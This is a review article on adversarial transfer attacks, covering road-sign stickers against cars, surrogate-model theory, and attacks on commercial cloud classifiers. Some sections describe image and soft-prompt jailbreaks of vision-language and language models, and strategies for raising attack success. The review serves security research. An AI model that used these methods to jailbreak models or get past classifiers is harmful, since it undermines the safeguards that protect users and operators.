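# Whether attacks on one AI-enabled system work on another, and how far domain customisation prevents it

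## What it means for an attack to transfer

In a transfer attack, someone prepares an attack on one machine-learning model and then uses it against another. A sticker pattern that hides a stop sign from a published sign detector may not hide it from a car on the road. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks on four production cars. Of their 30 test combinations, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time.

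The difference matters to anyone who has to vouch for a product that contains a learned model. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, observes that organisations increasingly rely on pretrained models, either using them directly or training them further for their own tasks. If further training stops an attack from working, the product's maker can learn little from a weakness found in a research model, but if the attack still works, anyone with a copy of a public model can use it to develop and test an attack on the product.

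### Systems, models and attackers

An AI-enabled system is a product or installation in which at least one function depends on a learned model. The system includes the sensors, software and operators as well as the model. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. In a car, the sign reader is a learned component, while the camera, display and driver are other parts of the system. NIST's glossary entry *attack surface* defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data. For a camera-based system, this includes anything in front of the lens.

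An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and posed the search for such inputs as an optimisation problem: given an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, find the smallest change r for which f(x + r) = l. Their changes were nearly invisible, but visible changes such as stickers on a road sign also count, since a person still reads the sign correctly.

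Solving that problem efficiently usually requires access to the model's internals, which attackers of commercial products rarely have. They therefore develop the attack on a stand-in, called the surrogate model, and then use it on the model they want to fool, called the target model. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the learning system, black-box if the attacker has little or none, and gray-box if the attacker knows, for example, the architecture but not the parameters.

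Black-box attackers differ in how much access they have to the target, though. Some can send it inputs and read its answers, which lets them build a surrogate that resembles it. Others have no contact with it until they try the attack. The researchers in the car tests were in the second group and had prepared their patterns entirely on detectors of their own choosing.

Szegedy and colleagues discovered transfer while studying these tiny changes to images. They found that images altered to fool one network also fooled others, even networks trained on entirely different examples, although they had expected the exact form of the changes to be specific to one training run. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an early explanation, attributing transfer to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against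 Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) then used transfer to attack models that the attacker cannot see. The researchers trained a surrogate model on the labels that the target returned to their queries, and used the surrogate to alter images. A digit classifier hosted by MetaMind misread 84.24% of the altered images. A few months later, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) showed that attacks also transfer between quite different learning techniques, for example from logistic regression to decision trees.

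### Another model, another system, another task

"Does the attack transfer?" can mean at least three things, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

Most published transfer rates concern transfer from one model to another. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define this as an altered input that fools a source model also fooling a second one, and they note that the research deals mainly with image classification. In the typical experiment, researchers feed a digital file directly into a standalone classifier and check only the label it returns.

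Transfer to another complete system requires more than transfer to another model, because something usually stands between a model's output and what the system does. Fooling the model on an input is model-level success, and changing what the whole system does is system-level success. An attack can succeed at either level and fail at the other. Three of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so hiding a sign requires fooling the detector throughout the approach, whereas a fake sign has to be detected only once.

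The remaining possibility is transfer to another task or setting. In the early results, Papernot and colleagues claimed transfer only between models that perform the same task, a condition that is easily lost in later discussion. *Beyond Boundaries* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists six directions in which an attack may transfer: to a different model, to a different data domain, from images to video, from image classification to object detection, from one piece of hardware to another, and from one input to others of the same kind. The last is best treated separately, because success against one model on a thousand photographs is not evidence that an attack works on a second model. Even a single car can contain more than one setting. The two sticker attacks that did work on a production car worked on its reading of stop signs but failed on its reading of speed limits.

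### Five layers of customisation

Domain customisation means the changes that fit a general learned method to one task or system. A maker can make them at five layers:

1. Sensor and input processing. This covers the camera, microphone or scanner, and whatever cropping, resizing or filtering comes before the model. Even the size of the image may count. Papernot and colleagues found that weak alterations transferred better on small colour pictures of traffic signs than on grey digits, and thought the likely reason was that the colour pictures offer 3,072 values to alter and the digits only 784.
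2. Training data and labels. Here the maker decides which examples the model learns from and which categories it has to tell apart. A German benchmark of traffic signs has 43 classes; a car that only warns of stop signs needs far fewer.
3. Starting weights and fine-tuning. Many makers start from a base model, a pretrained model that is often public, and fine-tune it, which means that they train it further on data for their own task. If the base model is public, the attacker can take it as a surrogate and begin with something closely related to the target. The architecture belongs here too, since weights only fit the architecture that they came from.
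4. Logic around the model. Thresholds, memory, plausibility checks, a second sensor or a vote among several models all sit here. Such logic can stop an attack, but a vote is no guarantee. Papernot and colleagues let five models of different types decide by majority, and the group still misread 44.14% of the images that they had altered to fool just one of its members.
5. Tools and permissions. NIST describes language models that query company databases, browse the web or work in a command terminal. Customisation at this layer tends to enlarge the attack surface, because every document the system can read is another way in, and every permission makes a successful attack worth more.

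A transfer result is hard to interpret without knowing which of these layers differed between the surrogate and the target. In the cleanest experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, two networks of identical design learned from separate halves of the same collection of digits, so little other than the training data differed. The MetaMind classifier and its surrogate differed in both training data and weights, but the altered digits still went directly into the classifier, without a camera or any surrounding logic. A production car may differ from a public detector at any of the first four layers, and its maker doesn't publish which, so it is hard to say what protected the cars in the 28 combinations that failed.

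### How to count success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model makes the error the attacker chose, such as classifying a stop sign as a yield sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a 2017 study of large image models in which untargeted examples that transferred were easy to find, but targeted examples rarely produced the attacker's chosen label on another model. The transfer rate for untargeted attacks therefore tends to overstate how often an attacker who needs a particular error would succeed. The distinction disappears when there are only two classes. For example, a malware detector that misclassifies a malicious file can only label it harmless.

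Some cases fall in between. The MetaMind classifier's errors were untargeted but far from random. As Papernot and colleagues strengthened their alterations, the classifier came to label most digits as 4s or 8s, and at one setting it labelled 89% of the 3s as 8s. The attackers hadn't chosen that outcome, but they could have predicted it after a few trials.

The transfer success rate is the share of transferred attacks that work on the target, and it depends on which attacks are counted in the denominator. Suppose an attacker prepares 100 attacks, of which 80 succeed on the surrogate and 20 succeed on both models. The rate is 20% (20/100) if all the attacks are counted, but 25% (20/80) if only those that worked on the surrogate are.

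Both conventions are in use. Gu and colleagues define a "fooling rate" as Q/P, where P is the number of examples that fool the source model and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. This gives 25% in the example. But they describe it in their table of terms as the percentage of images that the target misclassifies, without that condition. Papernot and colleagues report two figures over all altered inputs, a "success rate" for errors by the surrogate and "transferability" for errors by the target. The second figure includes attacks that fail on the surrogate but fool the target. If 3 of the 20 failures in the example did so, the target would err on 23 inputs, giving a third result of 23%.

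The choice of denominator hardly matters when an attack almost always works at the source. On traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues' surrogates misclassified more than 98.98% of the altered images and the target misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03%, so changing the denominator moves the result by less than one percentage point. The choice matters a great deal when the attack is weak at the source. If 10 attacks in 100 fool the surrogate and 5 fool both models, one author can correctly report 5% of all attacks and another 50% of those that fooled the surrogate. The second figure, the conditional rate, is the better guide to whether two models share a weakness. It may also be closer to what a careful attacker would achieve, since he can test attacks on the surrogate first and discard those that fail. The rate over all attacks suits an evaluator who wants to know what share of a fixed set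 of test inputs fools the target.

A high success rate on the surrogate model does not guarantee a high rate on the target. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, reports that attacks which refine their alteration over many steps can transfer less well than cruder one-step attacks, apparently because the refined alteration fits the surrogate too closely.

Any transfer rate also needs to be reported with the target's error rate without an attack and the size of the alteration. In the experiment with separate halves, Szegedy and colleagues found that the network that had never seen the attacker's training data misread 5.9% of the altered digits. It also misread 2.4% of digits with random noise of similar strength, so the attack itself accounts for perhaps 3.5 percentage points. When they scaled the same changes up from about 0.06 to 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to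 1, errors on that network rose to 43%, while random noise of the new strength still caused only 2.7%. The same pair of models can therefore be evidence of weak or strong transfer, depending on the size of the alteration.

The transfer rate also depends on the direction of the attack. In another of their tests, digits altered to fool a larger network fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, while digits altered to fool the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time, with alterations of roughly equal size. A rate measured from a surrogate to a target therefore can't be assumed to hold in reverse.

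Studies of complete systems also measure success differently. Earlier work on road signs mostly averaged results over video frames. Wang and colleagues recorded whether the car showed the sign when the driver needed it, with three drives for each combination. A percentage of frames can't be compared directly with a percentage of drives, even when the stickers are the same.

Even after all these corrections, a low rate is ambiguous, because the target may resist this particular attack or attacks in general. Liang and colleagues proposed a measure in 2021, also described by Gu and colleagues, that separates the two possibilities. It divides the change that the transferred attack causes in the target's output by the change that a direct attack on the target causes, both measured with a loss function. A ratio near 1 means that the attacker lost almost nothing by working on a surrogate. A ratio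 near 0 means that the target is open to attack but the surrogate was a poor guide to it. Computing the denominator requires white-box access to the target, so usually only the maker of a closed product can calculate the ratio.

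## Why attacks transfer between models, and when they do not

For small alterations, a short calculation approximates Liang and colleagues' ratio of transferred to direct damage. It also shows what must differ between two models before an attack on one fails on the other.

### The angle between two gradients

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) starts from the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's answer is. Training makes the loss small, and an attacker tries to make it large on a particular input. The gradient of the loss lists how quickly the loss rises as each input value increases. Let t be the target's gradient at some image, s the surrogate's gradient at the same image, and r the attacker's change to the image. The attacker knows s but not t, and must keep the Euclidean length of r (the square root of the sum of its squared entries)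 within a limit ε.

1. If r is small, the target's loss rises by about r · t. This is the inner product of the two lists: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results.
2. On the surrogate, the same approximation gives a rise of r · s. The rise is largest when r points in the direction of s and uses up the whole limit, so the attacker chooses r = ε s/‖s‖, where ‖s‖ is the length of s.
3. On the target, this change raises the loss by about ε (s · t)/‖s‖.
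4. An attacker who knew t would have chosen r = ε t/‖t‖ and raised the target's loss by about ε‖t‖.
5. Dividing the rise under the transferred attack by the rise under the direct attack leaves (s · t)/(‖s‖‖t‖), which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

Suppose that ‖t‖ is 4, ε is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.3. A direct attack raises the target's loss by 2, and the transferred attack raises it by 0.6, or 30% as much. Whether an attack succeeds depends on how far the loss must rise before the target errs, so this doesn't mean that 30% of attacks transfer. If a rise of 0.5 is enough on this image, both attacks succeed, but if it takes a rise of 1, only the direct attack does. An attacker who can make larger changes, with ε at 1.67, could also raise the loss by 2 with the transferred attack, provided that the approximation still holds at that size.

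A cosine of 0.3 is far larger than chance would produce. A digit image has 784 pixels, and two random directions in 784 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, positive or negative.

The cosine formula is exact only if the limit on the attack is Euclidean and the loss is linear near the image. If the attacker can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, the best attack uses only the signs of the entries in s, and the formula changes slightly. Real losses also curve. In tests of poisoning, where the attacker tampers with training data, Demontis and colleagues sometimes found that the transferred attack did more damage than the direct one, which is impossible under the formula because a cosine can't exceed 1. They attribute this to smoother surrogates, on which the search for an attack is less likely to get stuck at a poor solution.

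### Alignment, complexity and overshoot

Demontis and colleagues tested the account on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android apps, some of them malicious. They used linear classifiers, small neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. For the digits, the target and surrogate each learned from a different set of 5,900 images, and the attacker sent the target no queries. Transferred attacks stayed more effective when the two models' gradients were better aligned. The cosine between the gradients correlated with the target's error rate under a transferred attack divided by its error rate under a direct one. The cosine is quick to compute and doesn't require running an attack, but like Liang and colleagues' ratio, it requires access to the target.

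Complex models, meaning those with more capacity to fit their training data closely, were more vulnerable as targets than simple ones of the same type, because their losses react more strongly to small changes in the input. But complex surrogates were less useful to the attacker. Their losses have bumps that depend on which examples they were trained on, and an attack that exploits such a bump may not work on another model. Simple surrogates did better on average, even with only a fifth of the surrogate training data. The neural networks in these tests had only two hidden layers of 50 or 200 neurons, so the results are weak evidence about which surrogate works best against a large modern model.

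Which changes the attacker can make also matters. Random forests failed easily on the digits, where the attack changed nearly every pixel slightly. One tree separated 8s from 9s at a pixel value of 0.002, so raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 caused an error. The forests were much more robust on the apps, where the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 features.

Attacks also tend to transfer better when they push an input well past the surrogate's decision boundary (the border between inputs that receive different labels) than when they stop just beyond it. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured these distances for handwritten digits. On average, the boundary lay 1.64 from the image in the direction of attack, and the boundaries of two neural networks were only 0.32 apart, so an attack of size 5 usually crosses both. Giving the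 target adversarial training, a defence in which a model learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones, widened the gap to 0.63, but the total distance was still well below 5. The paper concludes that this early form of adversarial training mostly damaged the gradients that a direct attacker relies on and left the boundary roughly where it was.

Some pairs of models share far more weaknesses than others. For one pair of networks, Tramèr and colleagues found on average 44 mutually perpendicular directions in which shifting an image fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of these also fooled the target. For a pair of convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, about 15 directions fooled the surrogate and about 2 of these also fooled the target.

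### Fragile features in the training data

The gradient account doesn't explain why separately trained models should have similar gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the similarity to the training data. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so that f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker alters every input, within the allowed limit, to make y · f(x) as low as possible. Many features are useful but not robust. Training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust.

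Their main experiment tested whether such fragile features carry real information. The researchers altered photographs slightly so that a standard classifier assigned them a wrong class, then relabelled them with that class. To a person, these looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers trained new classifiers on them and tested the classifiers on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, the new classifiers reached 63.3% accuracy when the wrong classes were picked at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harsher version, all photographs from the same original class received the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

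So the alterations contained patterns that help to classify pictures, and any other model that learned those patterns should be open to the same attack. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made the harsher collection with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and trained five other designs on it. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the collection. This is a correlation across five designs, but the theory had predicted it.

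A result from Tramèr and colleagues supports this, because their attack used no surrogate model. They computed the difference between the average handwritten 3 and the average 7, then shifted each digit towards the other class. People could still read the digits, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a simple neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. Keeping a model secret may therefore protect it less than it seems to in a field with plenty of public data.

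Some adversarial examples have a cause other than shared fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. They cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new model cannot learn to classify. This result also supports the link between transfer and shared features.

### Accurate models that share no weakness

Even if the shared features come from the data, an attack on one accurate but fragile model may not work on another trained for the same task, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with a constructed example. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to distinguish 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then added an artificial mark to two pixels in the centre of every image. In the 3s, one of these pixels was positive and the other negative, while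 in the 7s both had the same sign. A linear model can't use this cue, because neither pixel is informative without the other. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product identifies the digit perfectly.

After training on the marked images, both models were still easy to fool, but attacks on one no longer worked on the other. The linear model had the old weakness, and the quadratic model failed when the attacker flipped the signs of the two pixels. An attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both models.

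The example is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether real data behave this way. But it shows why a low transfer rate is ambiguous. The quadratic model was immune to attacks from the linear model because it relied on a cue that anyone who knew about it could reverse by changing two pixels.

They also describe a thought experiment relevant to the choice of sensors, in which two models read entirely separate parts of the input. An attack made for one cannot affect the other, but an attack made on a third model that reads all of the input should still transfer to both.

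### Jailbreak images that failed to transfer

Given this history, researchers expected images to be an easy way to attack vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. These models commonly join a vision encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, to a language model through a small connector. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 such models to look for transferable, universal image jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse, and a universal image jailbreak is a single image that works for many different requests.

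One study optimised images against 30 models, one model at a time. Every image jailbroke its own model, and none transferred to any other, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

Partial transfer appeared only between near-identical models. Four of the models shared starting weights and basic training data, and three of them also learned from additional data. An image made for the first model raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, while the first model reached about 87.5%. The scores are ratings by another language model, Claude 3 Opus, of how harmful and helpful the answers were, not transfer success rates. Further training also weakened transfer. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data had little effect on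 the same model after three passes, raising its score from about 30% to about 40%.

One change in the training procedure blocked transfer altogether. In the attacked model, the connector and the language model were trained together from the start. The image had no effect on an otherwise identical model whose connector was first trained alone.

Attacks transferred much better when the attacker had several models closely related to the target. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image against eight models that each differed from the target or its siblings in one detail of training. The image scored near the maximum on the target, except when the target was the model with the separate first stage. If a product starts from a public base model, an attacker could try to produce such related models by training copies of the base in slightly different ways. The researchers largely failed to find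 transferable image jailbreaks despite a serious effort, but they do not claim that such jailbreaks are impossible.

### The same function with different internals

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) try to explain why image jailbreaks failed to transfer between models when text jailbreaks and altered photographs had done so. They distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its representation, the list of numbers the model computes internally from the input.

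Their mathematical case has two networks that always give the same output but represent the input differently. The first computes a representation φ(x) of H numbers and multiplies it by a list of weights w, so its output is w · φ(x). The second uses Q⁻¹φ(x) as its representation and Qᵀw as its weights, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel when these are multiplied, so its output is also w · φ(x).

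For example, suppose one network represents an image as (3, 1) and applies weights (2, 0), which gives an output of 6. A second network stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, as (1, 3), and applies weights (0, 2), so it also outputs 6. If an attacker alters the image so that the first representation becomes (4, 1), the second becomes (1, 4), and both outputs rise to 8. But if the attacker adds (1, 0) directly to each network's representation, the first output rises to 8 while the second stays at 6, because the second network gives the first position no weight.

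The two networks compute the same function, so they give the same output on every input, including altered ones, and every input attack transfers perfectly. A representation attack r changes the first network's output by w · r and the second's by w · (Qr). These changes are equal for every r only if Qᵀw = w, which means the two representations must be aligned, at least in the direction that the weights use.

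To see how likely that is, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection. The best attack of a given size on the first network points along w, and the fraction of its harm that carries over to the second network is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. The gradient account uses the same cosine. The two networks compute the same function, so their gradients with respect to the input are identical and have a cosine of 1, but their gradients with respect to the representation are w and Qᵀw, which are almost perpendicular when Q is random.

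The average share is zero, since the attack is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. Ignoring the sign, the average share is about √(2/(πH)). For H = 512 this is about 0.035, so about 3.5% of the effect carries over to the second network, and for H = 4,096 it is about 0.012. By the paper's own formula, the magnitude of harm falls in proportion to 1/√H, not exponentially with H as the paper describes. The probability of a large share does fall exponentially. For H = 512, the paper's bound puts the chance of a share of 0.3 or more, in either direction, below one in a billion.

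#### Experiments on real models

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't differ by a random rotation, so their argument depends largely on experiments. They began with ten ResNet18 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point and were each about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10. They looked for a single alteration that would make a classifier mistake 20 pictures of one class for a chosen other class. Alterations added to the pictures worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers that the attacker had not used. Alterations added to an internal layer still fooled the attacked classifiers but mostly failed on the others, though they occasionally succeeded at the first layer. Targeted attacks usually transfer poorly, so the input attacks probably transferred partly because the ten classifiers were so similar.

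For language models, the researchers compared text jailbreaks with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that an attacker inserts in front of the user's words after the model has converted those words into numbers. They optimised soft prompts of 80 lists against eight models, in three groups whose members shared the same internal width. The soft prompts often jailbroke the model they were optimised against but almost never jailbroke another. This is weaker evidence than the classifier test because the soft prompts varied widely in strength between random starts, and the researchers took their figures for text jailbreaks from earlier work instead of running their own comparison.

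Gupta and colleagues addressed the puzzle more directly by testing 16 vision-language models from the same family that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. They optimised a text jailbreak on two models and tried it, without any picture, on the other 14. Some attacks reached a 100% success rate on models they had not been optimised on, though the rate for a single attack could range from 0% to 100% across those models. Transfer seemed stronger between models that shared a language model, while sharing a vision encoder made little difference.

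The researchers also looked for cases where representation attacks should work. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model on three different datasets for up to 800 steps, saving copies along the way to produce 13 related models. Soft prompts transferred well among these models, whose internal representations had stayed similar. The average cosine between their representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. A second similarity measure was less informative because some independent pairs scored as high as the related ones.

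In a final test, they skipped the vision encoder and connector and optimised the numbers that the connector would normally pass on. These attacks did transfer to other models. That suggests the image attacks of Schaeffer and colleagues lost their effect in the connector.

#### How far this solves the puzzle

Gupta and colleagues conclude that an image attack behaves like a representation attack, because each model's own connector translates the image before the language model receives it. The last experiment supports this conclusion, but the theorem doesn't imply it. An image is an input to the whole system, so if two vision-language models computed the same function of image and text, every image attack would transfer between them. The failures therefore mean that the models respond differently to the attack images, even if they describe ordinary photographs in much the same way. A plausible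 reason is that each model's connector was trained separately.

The explanation also covers only models with a separate connector, and the experiments did not include models that learn text and images together from the start. Some image attacks transfer more easily. Gupta and colleagues list successful ones with narrower goals than a universal jailbreak, and researchers have also misled commercial multimodal models with images.

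### What this predicts for customisation

None of these experiments tested a customised product, so their implications for customisation are inferred. If a maker changes how a model computes its answers without changing the answer to any possible input, for example by reordering the network's internal units, attacks through the input should transfer in full. Gupta and colleagues suggest that randomly permuting weights might block attacks on representations, but this would not protect against a sticker, a sound or a sentence, and most outside attackers can attack only through the input.

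However, the condition is strict because the models also have to agree on altered inputs. Equal accuracy on ordinary test data is not enough, as the marked digits showed. Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's answers, so the theorem alone can't settle whether an attack survives it. That depends on how much the model's response to the altered input has changed. The 13 Llama models still shared weaknesses after 800 steps of fine-tuning, while in the other experiment two further passes through the training data removed most of the effect of a jailbreak image. The two experiments used different models and attacks, so they can't establish how many training steps would make a product safe.

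Changes that alter which fragile features a model can use are more promising. A different sensor may remove a pattern before it reaches the model, and different training data may make another pattern more useful. Either change could reduce how often attacks transfer from public models, but it might not reduce the success of an attacker who obtains similar data and trains a better surrogate.

### Whether unpredictable transfer is a small threat

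*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) argues that researchers have exaggerated the danger of transferred attacks by reporting average success rates. An attacker needs to know whether a particular adversarial example will fool a particular target. In the paper's example, someone who alters his face to get past an airport's recognition system would not accept even an 80% chance of success, because failure could be devastating for him.

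The conditions favoured the attacker because the surrogate and the 100 target models had the same design and training data, and differed only in their random starting weights. The experiment used 100 adversarial examples made from each of 1,000 handwritten digits, and every example fooled the surrogate. On average, an example fooled only 8% of the targets and made 2% output the attacker's chosen label. On CIFAR-10, with larger networks, the averages were 36% and 23%.

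They then prepared matching examples on two surrogates that again differed only in their starting weights. The outcomes on the targets agreed in about 80% of cases, but mostly because both versions failed. Among examples that fooled at least one target, agreement fell to 27% for untargeted attacks and 14% for targeted ones. When the targets were random forests, the average success rate on digits rose to 74%, but it correlated only weakly (0.24) with success on neural networks. There is good evidence that one surrogate is a poor guide to whether a particular attack will work on a particular target.

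The low averages do not show that the threat is small. They partly reflect the choice of attack, since Katzir and Elovici used a method that leaves examples very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, and such examples tend to transfer worst. Transfer was also somewhat predictable in their data. Examples made from the same digit had similar success rates, with an average spread of 0.02 against 0.18 over all examples, and a few digits yielded examples that fooled about 80% of the targets. An attacker who is free to choose the starting image could train many surrogates and keep the examples that fool most of them, though Katzir and Elovici did not test this strategy. For language models, researchers have since built a probe that predicts which prompts will transfer.

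Most importantly, an attacker who can easily make many attempts does not need to predict which ones will work. If each attempt has an 8% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 28 attempts is 1 − 0.92²⁸, or about 90%. If each has a 36% chance, six attempts give a 93% chance of at least one success. Attempts based on the same image tend to succeed or fail together, so the attacker would have to vary the starting image to come near these figures. But one success may be enough, because the same file will work again if the model is unchanged and always gives the same answer to the same file.

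Katzir and Elovici's conclusion therefore holds for attackers who get one chance and face serious consequences if they fail, and the more careful passages of their paper limit it in this way. It applies to the traveller at the airport, but it applies to someone uploading altered pictures to an automatic filter only if the operator limits or investigates repeated attempts.

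## Closed commercial classifiers

Companies that sell image recognition as an online service usually keep the model's weights, architecture and training data secret, so a transfer attacker has to guess them. Tests on commercial services suggest that this secrecy gives some protection, but the amount varies between products and has shrunk as attacks have improved. In 2022, most transferred attacks on four recognition services failed. By 2026, researchers could make most closed models they tested describe a picture as something else in more than half of attempts.

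### Four recognition services in 2022

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked four cloud services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, and the image services of Alibaba and Baidu. The attacks targeted two tasks, recognising objects and classifying faces as male or female. Google's service did not offer the second. Unlike the attackers of MetaMind's classifier, Mao and colleagues trained their surrogates only on public photographs, so the surrogates learned nothing from the targets.

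They varied the surrogate's architecture and depth, whether it started from pretrained weights, how they enriched its training data, and which of nine algorithms altered the images. They applied each of the 180 resulting combinations to the same 200 images, which gave 36,000 adversarial examples for each task.

Deciding whether an attack had worked was harder than in a laboratory, because these services return several labels at once, each with a confidence score, from a vocabulary the attacker doesn't know. For an ordinary photograph of a baseball, Rekognition returned "sports" at 91.7%, "sphere" at 86.7% and "baseball" at 78.9%. The surrogates had only ten classes of object, while the services used far more labels, some broader and some narrower than those ten.

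Mao and colleagues dealt with the vocabulary by hand. They looked at how each service labelled the unaltered images and listed the labels that would count as correct for each class. They also ignored labels below a confidence threshold, which they set at 50% for Google and AWS and at 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, whose services tend to give lower scores. They then calculated two rates, both as a share of all the images sent:

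- The misclassification rate counts images for which none of the remaining labels fits the true class.
- The matching rate counts images for which at least one remaining label fits the wrong class that the surrogate had assigned.

A service may return both the right label and the wrong one, so an image can count towards the matching rate without being misclassified. The matching rate is closer to a targeted success rate than the misclassification rate is, although the attacker didn't always choose the wrong class in advance.

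| Service | Objects misclassified | Objects matching the surrogate's error | Women classified as men | Men classified as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | not offered | not offered |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

These are averages over the 162 combinations that used ResNet surrogates, so they show roughly what an attacker would achieve with randomly chosen settings. The choice of service explained about 65% of the variation in the object misclassification rate, and the choice of algorithm another 24%. No service was the most robust on every measure. Alibaba's service misclassified objects least often but repeated the surrogate's error almost as often as Google's, while Baidu's did the reverse.

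Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these figures, because the lists of acceptable labels and the thresholds differ between services. A higher threshold discards more labels, which tends to raise the misclassification rate and lower the matching rate.

#### How much of this was transfer

The misclassification rates also include errors that have little to do with a weakness shared by surrogate and target. In a separate test that used no gradients, the researchers added random noise to the images, changing every value by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and drew new noise until a pattern fooled the surrogate. Google's service misclassified 39.1% of these images, Baidu's 36.7%, Alibaba's 25.4% and AWS's 16.5%, all well above the averages in the table.

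Mao and colleagues conclude that the total size of an alteration matters more than the largest change to any single value. In their data, the alteration's Euclidean length had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the misclassification rate, compared with at most 0.41 for the largest single change. This also suggests that many of the errors occurred simply because the images were degraded. Separating the effect of degradation from that of the attack would require comparing these images with equally noisy ones that were not selected using a surrogate. The matching rate is less affected by this problem, because noise alone should not favour the surrogate's particular error, but its highest average was only 10%.

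#### Which laboratory findings held up

The clearest finding that held up was that crude attacks transfer better than refined ones. A simple one-step attack produced an object misclassification rate 7 percentage points higher than the study's reference algorithm did, while two attacks that search for the smallest alteration that works produced rates about 5 points lower. This fits the earlier observation that an alteration can adapt too closely to the surrogate.

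The matching rates were low but clearly above zero, which only partly supports an earlier claim that targeted attacks almost never transfer. However, some of the acceptable labels were broad, such as "sports", and the researchers acknowledge that including them makes matches more likely.

Demontis and colleagues' advice to use simple surrogates did not carry over well. Among ResNet surrogates, depth made no measurable difference for objects, though the shallowest did best on faces. In VGG, an older family of image networks, the 16-layer version beat both shallower and deeper ones by about 8 points. These results don't quite contradict the advice, because Demontis and colleagues defined complexity by how the loss behaves, not by the number of layers. Mao and colleagues also found that no architecture was best throughout, although an earlier laboratory study had singled out VGG.

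How far an image was pushed past the surrogate's decision boundary predicted its success on the services well only when distance was measured as the gap between the surrogate's probabilities for its top two classes. The gap between the raw scores for those classes was a poor predictor.

Pretraining made the surrogates about 5% more accurate. For objects, it raised the matching rate by 2 points but lowered the misclassification rate by almost 2 points. This was the most surprising result, because a more accurate surrogate might be expected to resemble a commercial model more closely, and both rates should have moved in the same direction if similarity were a single quantity. A service's accuracy on ordinary images also did not indicate how well it would resist an attack.

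### Making a model describe another picture

Newer commercial products often use vision-language (multimodal) models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90% against three of OpenAI's closed models. These are far higher than the 2022 rates, but the task and scoring were different.

The researchers took pairs of unrelated pictures and altered the first in each pair so that the target model would describe it as if it were the second. They used three public versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, as surrogates, and altered the first picture until these models represented parts of it similarly to parts of the second. Each colour value could change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 6% of the range. The main test used 100 pairs.

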